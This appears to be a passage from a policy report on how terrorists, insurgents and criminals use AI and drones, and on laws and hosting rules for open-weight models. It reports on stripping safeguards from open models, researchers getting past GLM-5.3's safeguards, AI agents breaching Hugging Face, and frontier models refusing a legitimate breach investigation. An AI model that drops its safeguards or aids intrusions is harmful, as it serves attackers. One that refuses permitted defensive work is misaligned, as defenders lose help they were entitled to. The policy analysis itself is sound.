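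Hadley's reply is convincing about availability but doesn't settle whether the technology is effective, which Cronin's list also requires. The reply also combines advantages that a single model rarely has. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars, while one that fits on a home computer is cheap and private but less capable. Hadley acknowledges that removing a model's safeguards can also make it perform worse.

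The use of ChatGPT in so many recorded cases doesn't refute Hadley either, because attackers had little reason to install a model while a familiar service answered enough of their questions. If hosted services get better at refusing, some attackers will probably look for an alternative, and small downloadable models should be good enough for many of them. Given the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found for models that run on a gaming computer, such a model from late 2026 could probably answer many questions about as well as the hosted chatbots that attackers used in 2025.

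CSIS expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", making less skilled attackers modestly more competent. It quotes Glazzard and his co-authors in support, so the two assessments aren't fully independent. CSIS also expects AI to help governments find terrorists, at some risk to privacy.

Small gains for individual attackers could still add up to many deaths. If 1,000 people a year began planning attacks and AI raised the share who succeed from 5% to 7%, there would be 20 more successful attacks a year, even if they all used familiar weapons. Glazzard and his co-authors could call this a gain in efficiency and Hadley could call it a serious threat, and both would be right. So they disagree partly about which changes deserve attention, and evidence alone can't resolve that question.

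### What would settle the factual questions

Police already hold the most useful evidence, which is attackers' conversations with AI. Experts could judge whether the advice was correct, whether the attacker followed it and whether an ordinary search would have provided the same thing. Courts and police could publish these judgements without publishing the advice. If most attackers ignored the answers or could easily have found them elsewhere, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. If a series of untrained people built working weapons from advice they couldn't have found otherwise, that would support Hadley's view.

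Researchers could also compare how attacks turn out. Many homemade bombs fail, so if AI helps novices, devices built with its help should fail less often than those built by similar people without it. This comparison could understate AI's effect, because chat records may help police stop plots by people who used it.

Conflict researchers record attacks in Nigeria by date and place, and these records could help test whether the training sessions made Boko Haram more effective. If Juelich or others could establish which commanders received training and when, they could check whether those commanders' attacks became deadlier, or whether they lost fewer fighters, compared with untrained commanders. Captured drones, new weapons or changes in the Nigerian army's tactics could also affect the results, so a single before-and-after comparison wouldn't be enough.

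If Hadley's argument about private models is right, police should find downloaded models on seized computers more often as hosted services improve their safeguards. Police could check this with little effort, but they would also need to note whether someone had removed the model's safeguards.

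## Armed groups' use of drones and open software

Armed groups have adopted drones much faster than they have adopted AI. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 nonstate groups that attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. ACLED records political violence worldwide, and its total includes both gangs that used a drone once and movements that hold territory. In the cases with enough detail to tell, a person flew the drone or set its route before launch, and neither requires AI. Some analysts say that armed groups already guide drones with AI, but nobody has publicly verified a case.

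### Four kinds of control

News reports use "autonomous" and "AI drone" for machines that leave very different decisions to a person.

| Kind of drone | What a person does | What the drone does by itself | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Steers it throughout, usually by live video | Stays level | No |
| Preset route | Enters a destination before launch | Flies there, usually by satellite navigation | No |
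| Target-tracking | Picks a target on a screen | Follows that target, even if the pilot loses contact | Usually, in the form of machine vision |
| Target-selecting | Launches it, perhaps with a search area or a type of target | Finds, chooses and attacks a target | Usually |

The *Uncrewed Aerial Systems Primer* (2023) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, similarly separates automation that follows fixed rules from AI that navigates or identifies objects. It treats the use of a weapon as a separate question, since a person may still decide whether to attack even when the drone navigates by itself.

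### Myanmar

The best-documented nonstate drone campaign is in Myanmar, where hundreds of resistance groups have fought the army since it seized power in 2021. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) records more than 2,100 drone strike events by these groups in over 600 places from December 2021 to mid-2025. The number of individual strikes is higher because ACLED counts all strikes on one place in one day as a single event and records strikes during a battle separately.

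Myanmar's insurgent groups started with Chinese farm and camera drones. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, writes that many new insurgents were young people from the cities who had fled the crackdown on protests, and that they used online videos and downloaded manuals as training material. Drones let them attack fortified positions they could not otherwise have reached.

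Most of these drones seem to have been remotely piloted, though some flights were partly automatic. The Standard's *Era of drones gets the drop on Myanmar* describes an attack in which a unit leader entered coordinates into a map on his phone. Minutes later, three drones reached an army position four kilometres away and dropped their bombs at the push of a button. This suggests that the drones followed a preset route and a person triggered the release.

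Sophisticated attacks took a lot of work. In November 2024, resistance groups sent 24 drones against an airbase and an infantry base in Meiktila, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. They had planned the operation for almost a year and lost a dozen drones in the trials and the attack.

Drone strikes by Myanmar's rebel groups then declined. The army put jammers around its larger bases and sent portable ones into the field to cut the radio link between drones and their pilots. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* reports that China also restricted exports of drones and other dual-use goods to Myanmar at the army's request. The price of a farm drone rose from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 in 2025. One small group told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers.

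The manuals and free software were still available during the decline, so a shortage of open knowledge can't explain it. Parts, money and radio links mattered more. The jammers' effect is also indirect evidence that few of these groups had drones that could finish an attack without a pilot.

### The Sahel and Latin America

JNIM, an alliance aligned with al-Qaeda, is the most active group in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) links it to more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in Mali, carried out more than half of the 2025 attacks. BBC's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*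 describes ordinary commercial drones, which people normally fly by remote control.

Former members of two Boko Haram factions described special units for using chatbots. One of those factions, Islamic State West Africa Province, has made only ten drone strikes since 2024, so having chatbots evidently did not make it a leading user of armed drones.

It can be unclear whether an attack involved drones at all. Islamic State's Sahel branch attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, in January 2026. Some reports said that drones had delivered the explosives, while others mentioned mortars and rocket-propelled grenades (Serwat, 2026, *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack*).

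Criminal groups in Latin America have also adopted drones quickly. Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America* cites ACLED's count of about 670 events involving armed drones since 2018, more than 72% of them between January 2025 and August 2026. The monthly average rose from roughly two events before 2025 to about 24 in that period. Mexican cartels use adapted commercial drones to watch police patrols and drop explosives on rivals and security forces. The experts Amaya consulted knew of no organised crime group in the region that had used drones designed to crash into a target.

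Two counts of drone attacks in Colombia differ widely, but both show a steep rise. The Guardian gives one count of 38 attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333. Innovation there extends beyond aircraft. War on the Rocks reports that Colombia's navy intercepted a smuggling vessel designed to be piloted remotely over the Starlink satellite network.

### State sponsors in Yemen and Lebanon

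The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, carried out ten armed drone attacks in 2016 and 2017 combined. They began producing drones on a large scale around 2018 with technology from Iran, according to ACLED's *Six Houthi drone warfare strategies* (2024). By the time of that report, ACLED had recorded 470 events involving their one-way attack drones, which explode above a target or crash into it. The long-range models typically fly to coordinates set before launch, so they depend more on engines and satellite navigation than on AI.

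The Houthis make some parts themselves but still need outside supplies. *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) describes an investigation of shipments that rival Yemeni forces seized in 2025, which included 750 tonnes of munitions and equipment. The research group Conflict Armament Research documented more than 800 components and found Iranian names on the missiles and labels showing which part belonged to which system. Its head of research called them "DIY kits". Yet only 5% of the components came from Iran, and the rest from 16 other countries and territories. Iran may therefore mainly contribute designs, organisation and a buying network, which a group can't download.

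Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon, relies on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using live video from the drone's camera. The Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) reports that most of the recent ones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Hezbollah has therefore overcome the jamming that hurt Myanmar's resistance while keeping humans in control. Its crews use a drone to find a target, a commander approves the strike, and a pilot then flies an attack drone to the target.

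ISW also describes "swarming" attacks in Lebanon, by which it means that operators send three or more drones at nearly the same time. Engineers often use the word for drones that coordinate with one another through software, and Hezbollah hasn't been shown to have such drones.

These piloted drones have done considerable harm. *Hezbollah's FPV Explosive Drone Threat* (Alma Center) reports that Hezbollah launched more than 80 explosive drones at Israeli forces over several weeks in spring 2026. About 15 hit, killing four soldiers and a civilian. *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026) reports that Hezbollah claimed more than 70 explosive-drone attacks between March and mid-August. The two figures aren't comparable, because one attack can involve several drones. Hezbollah also describes its drones inconsistently (Long War Journal,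 *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones*, 2026), so outsiders can't always tell which type it used.

Hezbollah had at least 90 drone operators in southern Lebanon. ISW thinks the group can train operators more quickly, since Ukrainian operators need three to five weeks. ISW attributes Hezbollah's slow start partly to commanders' attachment to rockets and missiles, an organisational obstacle of the kind adoption-capacity theory predicts. According to the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center's *Hezbollah Uses First Person View Drones Against Israel*, the group assembles drones from commercial products costing $300 to $400 and draws on Iranian knowledge and technology.

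A sponsor could also give a group AI guidance, sparing it the work of developing its own. According to CSIS, sponsors have reason to hold back because they usually want to avoid a direct confrontation with a stronger enemy, and because a group with advanced AI might develop abilities its sponsor did not anticipate or want. Those reasons apply less to a drone that only tracks a target its pilot has chosen, since such a drone is a more reliable version of a weapon the group already has.

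### The evidence for autonomy

The most direct claim about AI in nonstate drones concerns the Sahel. In Al Jazeera's *Are drones, AI making it harder to fight armed groups*, the analyst Lyammouri says that offline AI tools can help drones avoid detection and jamming, and that armed groups also use such tools to make training material and propaganda. The article names Mistral's open-weight model as an example. A language model can help a person find information or write a training guide, but steering an aircraft is a very different task. Lyammouri may have meant other software, though the article doesn't document a drone that used it.

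The better-known cases of autonomy involve states. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards Russian lines near Bakhmut with instructions to attack whatever they found. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the Ukrainians concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck." This was a single test, and the evidence is the account of the drone maker that disclosed it two years later.

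Russia has made more regular use of AI-enabled drones. OECD's *Russian Military Deploys AI-Enabled Shahed Drones for Autonomous Attacks in Ukraine* (2026) describes long-range drones with machine vision that can complete an attack after losing contact with their operator. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) describes an experimental drone that reportedly chose its own target in August. Both are machine-written summaries of news reports, so they are weak evidence of how autonomous the drones were. They do show that the autonomous attacks outsiders currently see are carried out by the armed forces of two states fighting a very large drone war.

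An armed group might already have used an autonomous drone without anyone recognising it as one. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), drones working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. From the ground, a drone that finds a vehicle by itself can look the same as one flown by a skilled pilot. Captured drones would provide better evidence, because investigators can examine their processors and software.

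In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects terrorists to carry out autonomous or partly autonomous attacks within a few years. He argues that free vision models are too imprecise for most military purposes but good enough for people willing to attack civilians. Fishman once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups. He has a declared commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety tools to AI developers.

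Fishman's argument about precision is sound, but it doesn't establish that terrorists will want autonomy. Crowds and shops seldom have jammers, so an attacker could use an ordinary piloted drone against them. Autonomy helps most against soldiers who jam radio signals, but soldiers also hide and use decoys, which makes targets harder for a simple model to recognise. Fishman doubts that such models would do well on the Ukrainian front. The strongest argument for his forecast is that autonomy could replace a pilot's skill, which would matter more to a lone attacker than to Hezbollah.

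### What open software provides

A small drone depends on an autopilot, a program that reads the drone's sensors and adjusts its motors many times a second to keep it stable. Some autopilots also follow a route. Hobbyists and researchers have published good autopilots for free, so an armed group doesn't need engineers who can write one. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, report that Islamic State has used commercial drones with open-source control software for almost a decade. This software spread long before capable open-weight language models existed.

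CSIS warns that terrorists could use image-recognition libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for finding objects in pictures, to identify targets without satellite navigation, though it does not claim to have observed this. The models involved can be tiny compared with a chatbot, and programs that recognise a car or a person have been free for years, so the months-long lag between open and closed language models is a poor guide to drones. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, one of the most popular of these programs, said in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research, partly because of its military applications.

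Robotics research also provides methods for navigation, coordination and control. ROS, a free collection of software that researchers developed for civilian robots, now has a military version. As with AI, finished software helps more people than a research paper on the same methods does.

Besides software, an armed group needs airframes, motors, batteries and explosives, and it must train pilots and replace what it loses. Myanmar's resistance groups once bought much of this equipment from shops across the border. By the time ZMINA published *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*, they reportedly couldn't even buy batteries. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, open-source knowledge, networks for sharing that knowledge, and improvised production.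 The decline since late 2024 shows how much the other three depend on commercial parts.

### Ukraine's volunteers and their state

Ukrainian civilians have adapted open tools quickly. In 2014 volunteers formed Aerorozvidka, which modified commercial drones for the army and helped create Delta, a battlefield-mapping system that the defence ministry later adopted. Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers widely use Betaflight, a free autopilot, in one-way attack drones.

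Ukrainian companies keep the cost of AI down with small models, cheap chips and fast training, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One product, Zvook, recognises approaching drones by their sound and sends the result to Delta within 12 seconds. Each listening station costs around $500, and the network covers about 20,000 square kilometres. An armed group could afford a few such stations, and probably also the chips and models for a vision-guided drone.

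But the Ukrainian government does much that an insurgent group can't do for itself. It buys drones in huge numbers, runs training and testing, and since 2023 has funded weapons start-ups through a programme called Brave1. Arnold notes that NATO countries help keep Ukraine supplied, while China does the same for Russia. Ukraine also has far more data for training vision models than an insurgent group does. The founder of OCHI, a system that collects video from drone crews, told Reuters in 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage.

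Resistance groups in Myanmar began attacking with drones in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and could download much of the same software as the Ukrainians. When jamming got worse, Ukrainian manufacturers turned to fibre-optic cables and machine vision, while some groups in Myanmar gave up on drones. State backing probably explains much of why Ukraine could keep adapting, though the two wars also differ in other ways.

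### Judging when robotics work is ready for misuse

Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that roboticists have paid too little attention to these risks. They propose judging how likely misuse is by asking:

- What the work does and how mature it is. Research on swarms offers more to an attacker than research on surgical robots, and tested software offers more than theory.
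- How its authors release it and to whom. A public code repository reaches more potential users than a restricted program, but poor documentation can make even public code hard to use.
- What expertise and resources someone would need to obtain, modify and misuse it.

They then consider who or what the harm would affect, whether it would be a single local event or a repeated one on a large scale, and whether the misuse would cause it directly. Their example scoring system rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two. A theoretical paper on coordinating attack drones might score 1 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a total of 3. A well-documented program for coordinating them might score 3 on both, for a total of 9.

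The scores are crude, since an unlikely catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can both score 3. But the criteria correctly measure openness by degree, and they explain why a mature autopilot has so far mattered more to armed groups than many papers on autonomous swarms. Righetti and Boulanin oppose closing robotics research indiscriminately. They recommend better education, rewards for assessing risk, limits on access to the most dangerous material, and agreed red lines.

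Their criteria would be more useful with a test of marginal risk. Several good autopilots are already free, so withholding another, even a mature one, would deny an armed group very little. They also overstate the case when they write that do-it-yourself mobile weapons are within reach of "any motivated individual or group". Myanmar's resistance had motivation, public support and years of practice, and many of its groups still struggled to keep drones in the air.

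Righetti and Boulanin also want roboticists to document real cases of misuse, including which technology people used and where. If investigators reported the software they found in captured drones, such a record could show whether armed groups were getting vision-guided weapons, and whether those weapons were built with public code or supplied by a state sponsor.

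## Laws, platform rules and voluntary limits on release

No general law in the United States, the European Union or China stops a company from publishing the weights of a highly capable model. The US government reviews some frontier models before release, but not open ones. EU law puts duties on developers of the largest models, open or closed, while China mainly regulates AI services offered to its own public. Limits on open release therefore depend mostly on developers' decisions and on the websites that host their files.

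### American reviews of closed models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whatever kind of model they use.

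The order does not mention open models. The framework that officials wrote to carry it out does, but the White House has kept the framework private. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models on the same day they presented it to companies.

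The exclusion looks odd on safety grounds, since nobody can undo an open release. The best argument for it is that open models lag behind closed ones, so officials who have tested the strongest closed models already know roughly what open ones will be able to do some months later. That gives officials a warning but no power to act on it. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and that smaller and open-source developers fear the framework will entrench closed models.

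*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes further voluntary commitments from September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) names the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia publish model weights, so the accord could affect some open releases, but no Chinese developer signed it.

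Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Another bill, the Great American AI Act, would suspend conflicting state laws for three years, but the company Enterprise DNA reports that it has stalled in the House.

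State laws therefore still apply. California's SB 53 requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. It treats open and closed models alike, but Kimi K2.5 was trained with only about 6% of the threshold amount of compute. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about such risks and rarely required specific safeguards.

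### European and Chinese rules

Under the EU's AI Act, developers who publish a model's weights, design and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and business customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

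The compute threshold misses some capable models, including Kimi K2.5. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to recognise the danger first. Some models that people call open may not qualify for the exemption, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that make certain commercial users negotiate separately, as Kimi K3's does.

The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would work for a closed service but would barely affect weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

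Tse and colleagues explain that under the EU rules, people who alter a model can become responsible for it if their changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines apply this to changes that used more than a third of the original training compute. Changing Kimi K2.5 that much would cost over $4 million. Removing a model's safeguards costs a tiny fraction of that, so by this measure the people who do it would not count as its developers. Many of them are also anonymous.

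China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of AI service to the public in mainland China. The rules exempt developers who don't serve that public, so they don't cover publishing model weights for foreigners to download. Tse and colleagues describe official guidance that goes further. This framework, from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Criminals have no reason to follow such terms, even if honest companies do.

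### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model offers the same combination of price and performance.

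IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one of them would take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. The committees accept that using American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

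The committees worry mainly about dependence. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody in China can switch off or raise the price of a copy that Airbnb already has. Airbnb would depend on Alibaba only for better versions. That could still matter, since the committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would probably reduce the supply of strong open weights more than any current American or European rule does.

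Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures might protect agencies and utilities from hidden flaws, but they would do very little about criminals, who could also download any good model the American initiative produced.

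The committees do mention the danger of misuse. They cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly combined a free Chinese security-testing tool with a DeepSeek model. These are among the few serious attacks in which public reports name an open-weight model. But DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the attacker may not have needed the weights.

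Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. The committees' own finding about price supports that warning.

### What hosting websites remove

Hugging Face bans models designed for attacks but has enforced the ban inconsistently. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that the same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed online, as did other people's models with labels that referred to attacks. If Hugging Face judges models by their descriptions, an uploader can avoid removal by calling a model a research tool.

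Some of these models are research tools. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, told reporters that most demand comes from legitimate researchers. The security expert Alan Woodward agreed that such models help professionals investigate flaws. But he thought the risks were obvious and that Hugging Face should discuss its policy. Stokel-Walker argues that the problem has become more pressing since Nvidia bought the platform. Nvidia has far more money for moderation than Hugging Face had, but it also sells the chips that run these models.

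Image tools seem to get even less attention. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's audit in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% had any moderation. Hugging Face could at least filter the output of such tools when they run on its own machines.

A ban on one site can also move models to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced it would remove models that imitate real people. Its users organised to save copies, and 404 Media later reported that Hugging Face was hosting 5,000 of them. Removal still makes models harder for casual users to find, but it works much better if the largest hosts act together.

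### Z.ai's delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. According to the model card, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" late in training. In a post quoted by Axios, the company wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needed "an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and acknowledged that it could not control the model once the weights were public.

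The weights appeared on 25 August after an 11-day delay, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. That gave security partners only a little time with the model before its public release. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Developers could hardly have fixed all of those in 11 days, and users would then have had to install the fixes. The delay does not seem to have produced strong safeguards either, since Anthropic's researchers later got past them with simple techniques.

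A longer delay might not have contained the capability. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and all its gains came from further training, so another well-equipped developer could have tried to make similar gains. Still, Z.ai set a useful precedent, because a company that competes by publishing its models accepted that it should warn defenders first.

Both sides of the dispute over openness used the episode. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but others with no such commercial interest share the concern.

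### The dispute over restriction

In July 2026, twenty-five companies signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026) lists CrowdStrike and Palantir among the signatories. In the letter, which Microsoft published, the companies argue that open models widen access, encourage competition and give Americans more control over technology they rely on. Tom's Hardware notes that the US government was then considering a ban on Chinese models, and that all the model developers who signed already publish weights. Nvidia and Microsoft also have a commercial interest, because they profit when more people need chips and computing power.

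Open models still have benefits. Airbnb can process its customers' messages without sending them to a model developer. DoorDash can choose among dozens of models and pay only to run them. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights, and outsiders can use the weights to check a developer's claims. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has also linked open models to national sovereignty, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

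Open weights do less to spread the power to build AI, because everyone else still depends on one of a few rich companies to publish the next model.

The best example of open models helping defenders is Hugging Face's response to a breach in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of its systems. *We Used AI to Catch the First Confirmed AI Agent Breach* (Gil, 2026) reports that the company used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. American frontier models refused to help with the investigation because of their safeguards, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's models, so keeping weights private did not prevent this attack.

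Closed developers could prevent such refusals by approving security teams in advance, but a victim without approval cannot wait days for it during an attack. As with marginal risk, the benefit to defenders depends on what a new open model adds to those already available. Hugging Face needed one capable open model and already had one, so its experience does not establish that defenders need every stronger model to be open too. According to SmarterX, Nvidia and about 70 partners have since formed an alliance to build open models and tools for defenders, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not part of it.

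People who favour restriction stress that nobody can undo the release of an open model, even if tests missed something dangerous in it. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

They also argue that attackers adapt faster. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to protect everything and may not trust an AI agent to change a live system. Zhang cites early polling in which experts tended to expect attackers to have the advantage in the short term. That fits the rise in attacks on Britain and Japan in autumn 2026, although nobody knows how much of the rise involved open models.

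Some people hold both views. CrowdStrike signed the July letter, and in November its chief executive, George Kurtz, warned that frontier capability was now available to anyone, "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". The two positions are compatible if most models should be open and a few should not. Following this approach, Tse and colleagues would allow full release of models whose risk stays acceptable even after someone alters them, stage or restrict the release of riskier ones, and suspend the release of any that cross a red line. They would also set the danger threshold lower for open models than for closed ones. The hard part is deciding who sets the red line, and a classified test run with a few large companies will not reassure small ones.

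### When one developer refuses

Any limit on release has to cope with the possibility that a capable developer in another country will ignore it.

| Measure | What it offers | If one developer abroad refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | A chance to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back | Others can test the model once it is available, but cannot stop its release |
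| Delayed release | Time to fix flaws and improve safeguards | The delay ends early if the other developer publishes an equally capable model |
| Access for vetted defenders first | A head start on finding and fixing flaws | Defenders keep their head start if they have a stronger model |
| Duties on hosting websites | Fewer altered models in easy reach | Large hosts can remove the model, but copies remain elsewhere |
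| Preparing defences during the lag | Less harm from any model, open or closed | Works just as well |

Testing can sometimes go ahead without much cooperation. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, but neither could have stopped the release. According to Zhang, government bodies in both countries have recognised restricting open release as one of the strongest available safeguards, but neither country has a clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

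Withholding a model delays access to its capabilities only until someone else publishes an equivalent. If one company waits six months and a rival releases a model of the same ability after two weeks, the effective delay is two weeks. Restraint is therefore most useful at the frontier, where no equivalent exists. The House committees report that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's decision gave Mozilla time to fix flaws in Firefox before others caught up.

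This is a good argument for giving defenders early access to the strongest closed models, even if no open developer agrees to wait. It is a weaker argument for asking a developer behind the frontier to delay for long, unless its closest rivals also delay.

Governments can require more of hosting websites in their jurisdiction. A large host could check models advertised for use in attacks, remove all copies of a banned model at once and share its findings with other hosts. A foreign site or private group could still share the files. These measures would mainly affect people who lack the skill or patience to look elsewhere. They may also be the people who most need a model that someone else has altered.

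Defence is the only measure that doesn't require developers' consent, and it helps against old models as well as new ones. The June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools. If the lag for hacking remains at four to seven months, these organisations have about that long to prepare for each new capability. A large software company can do a lot in that time, but a small hospital that cannot take its equipment offline for updates may need longer.
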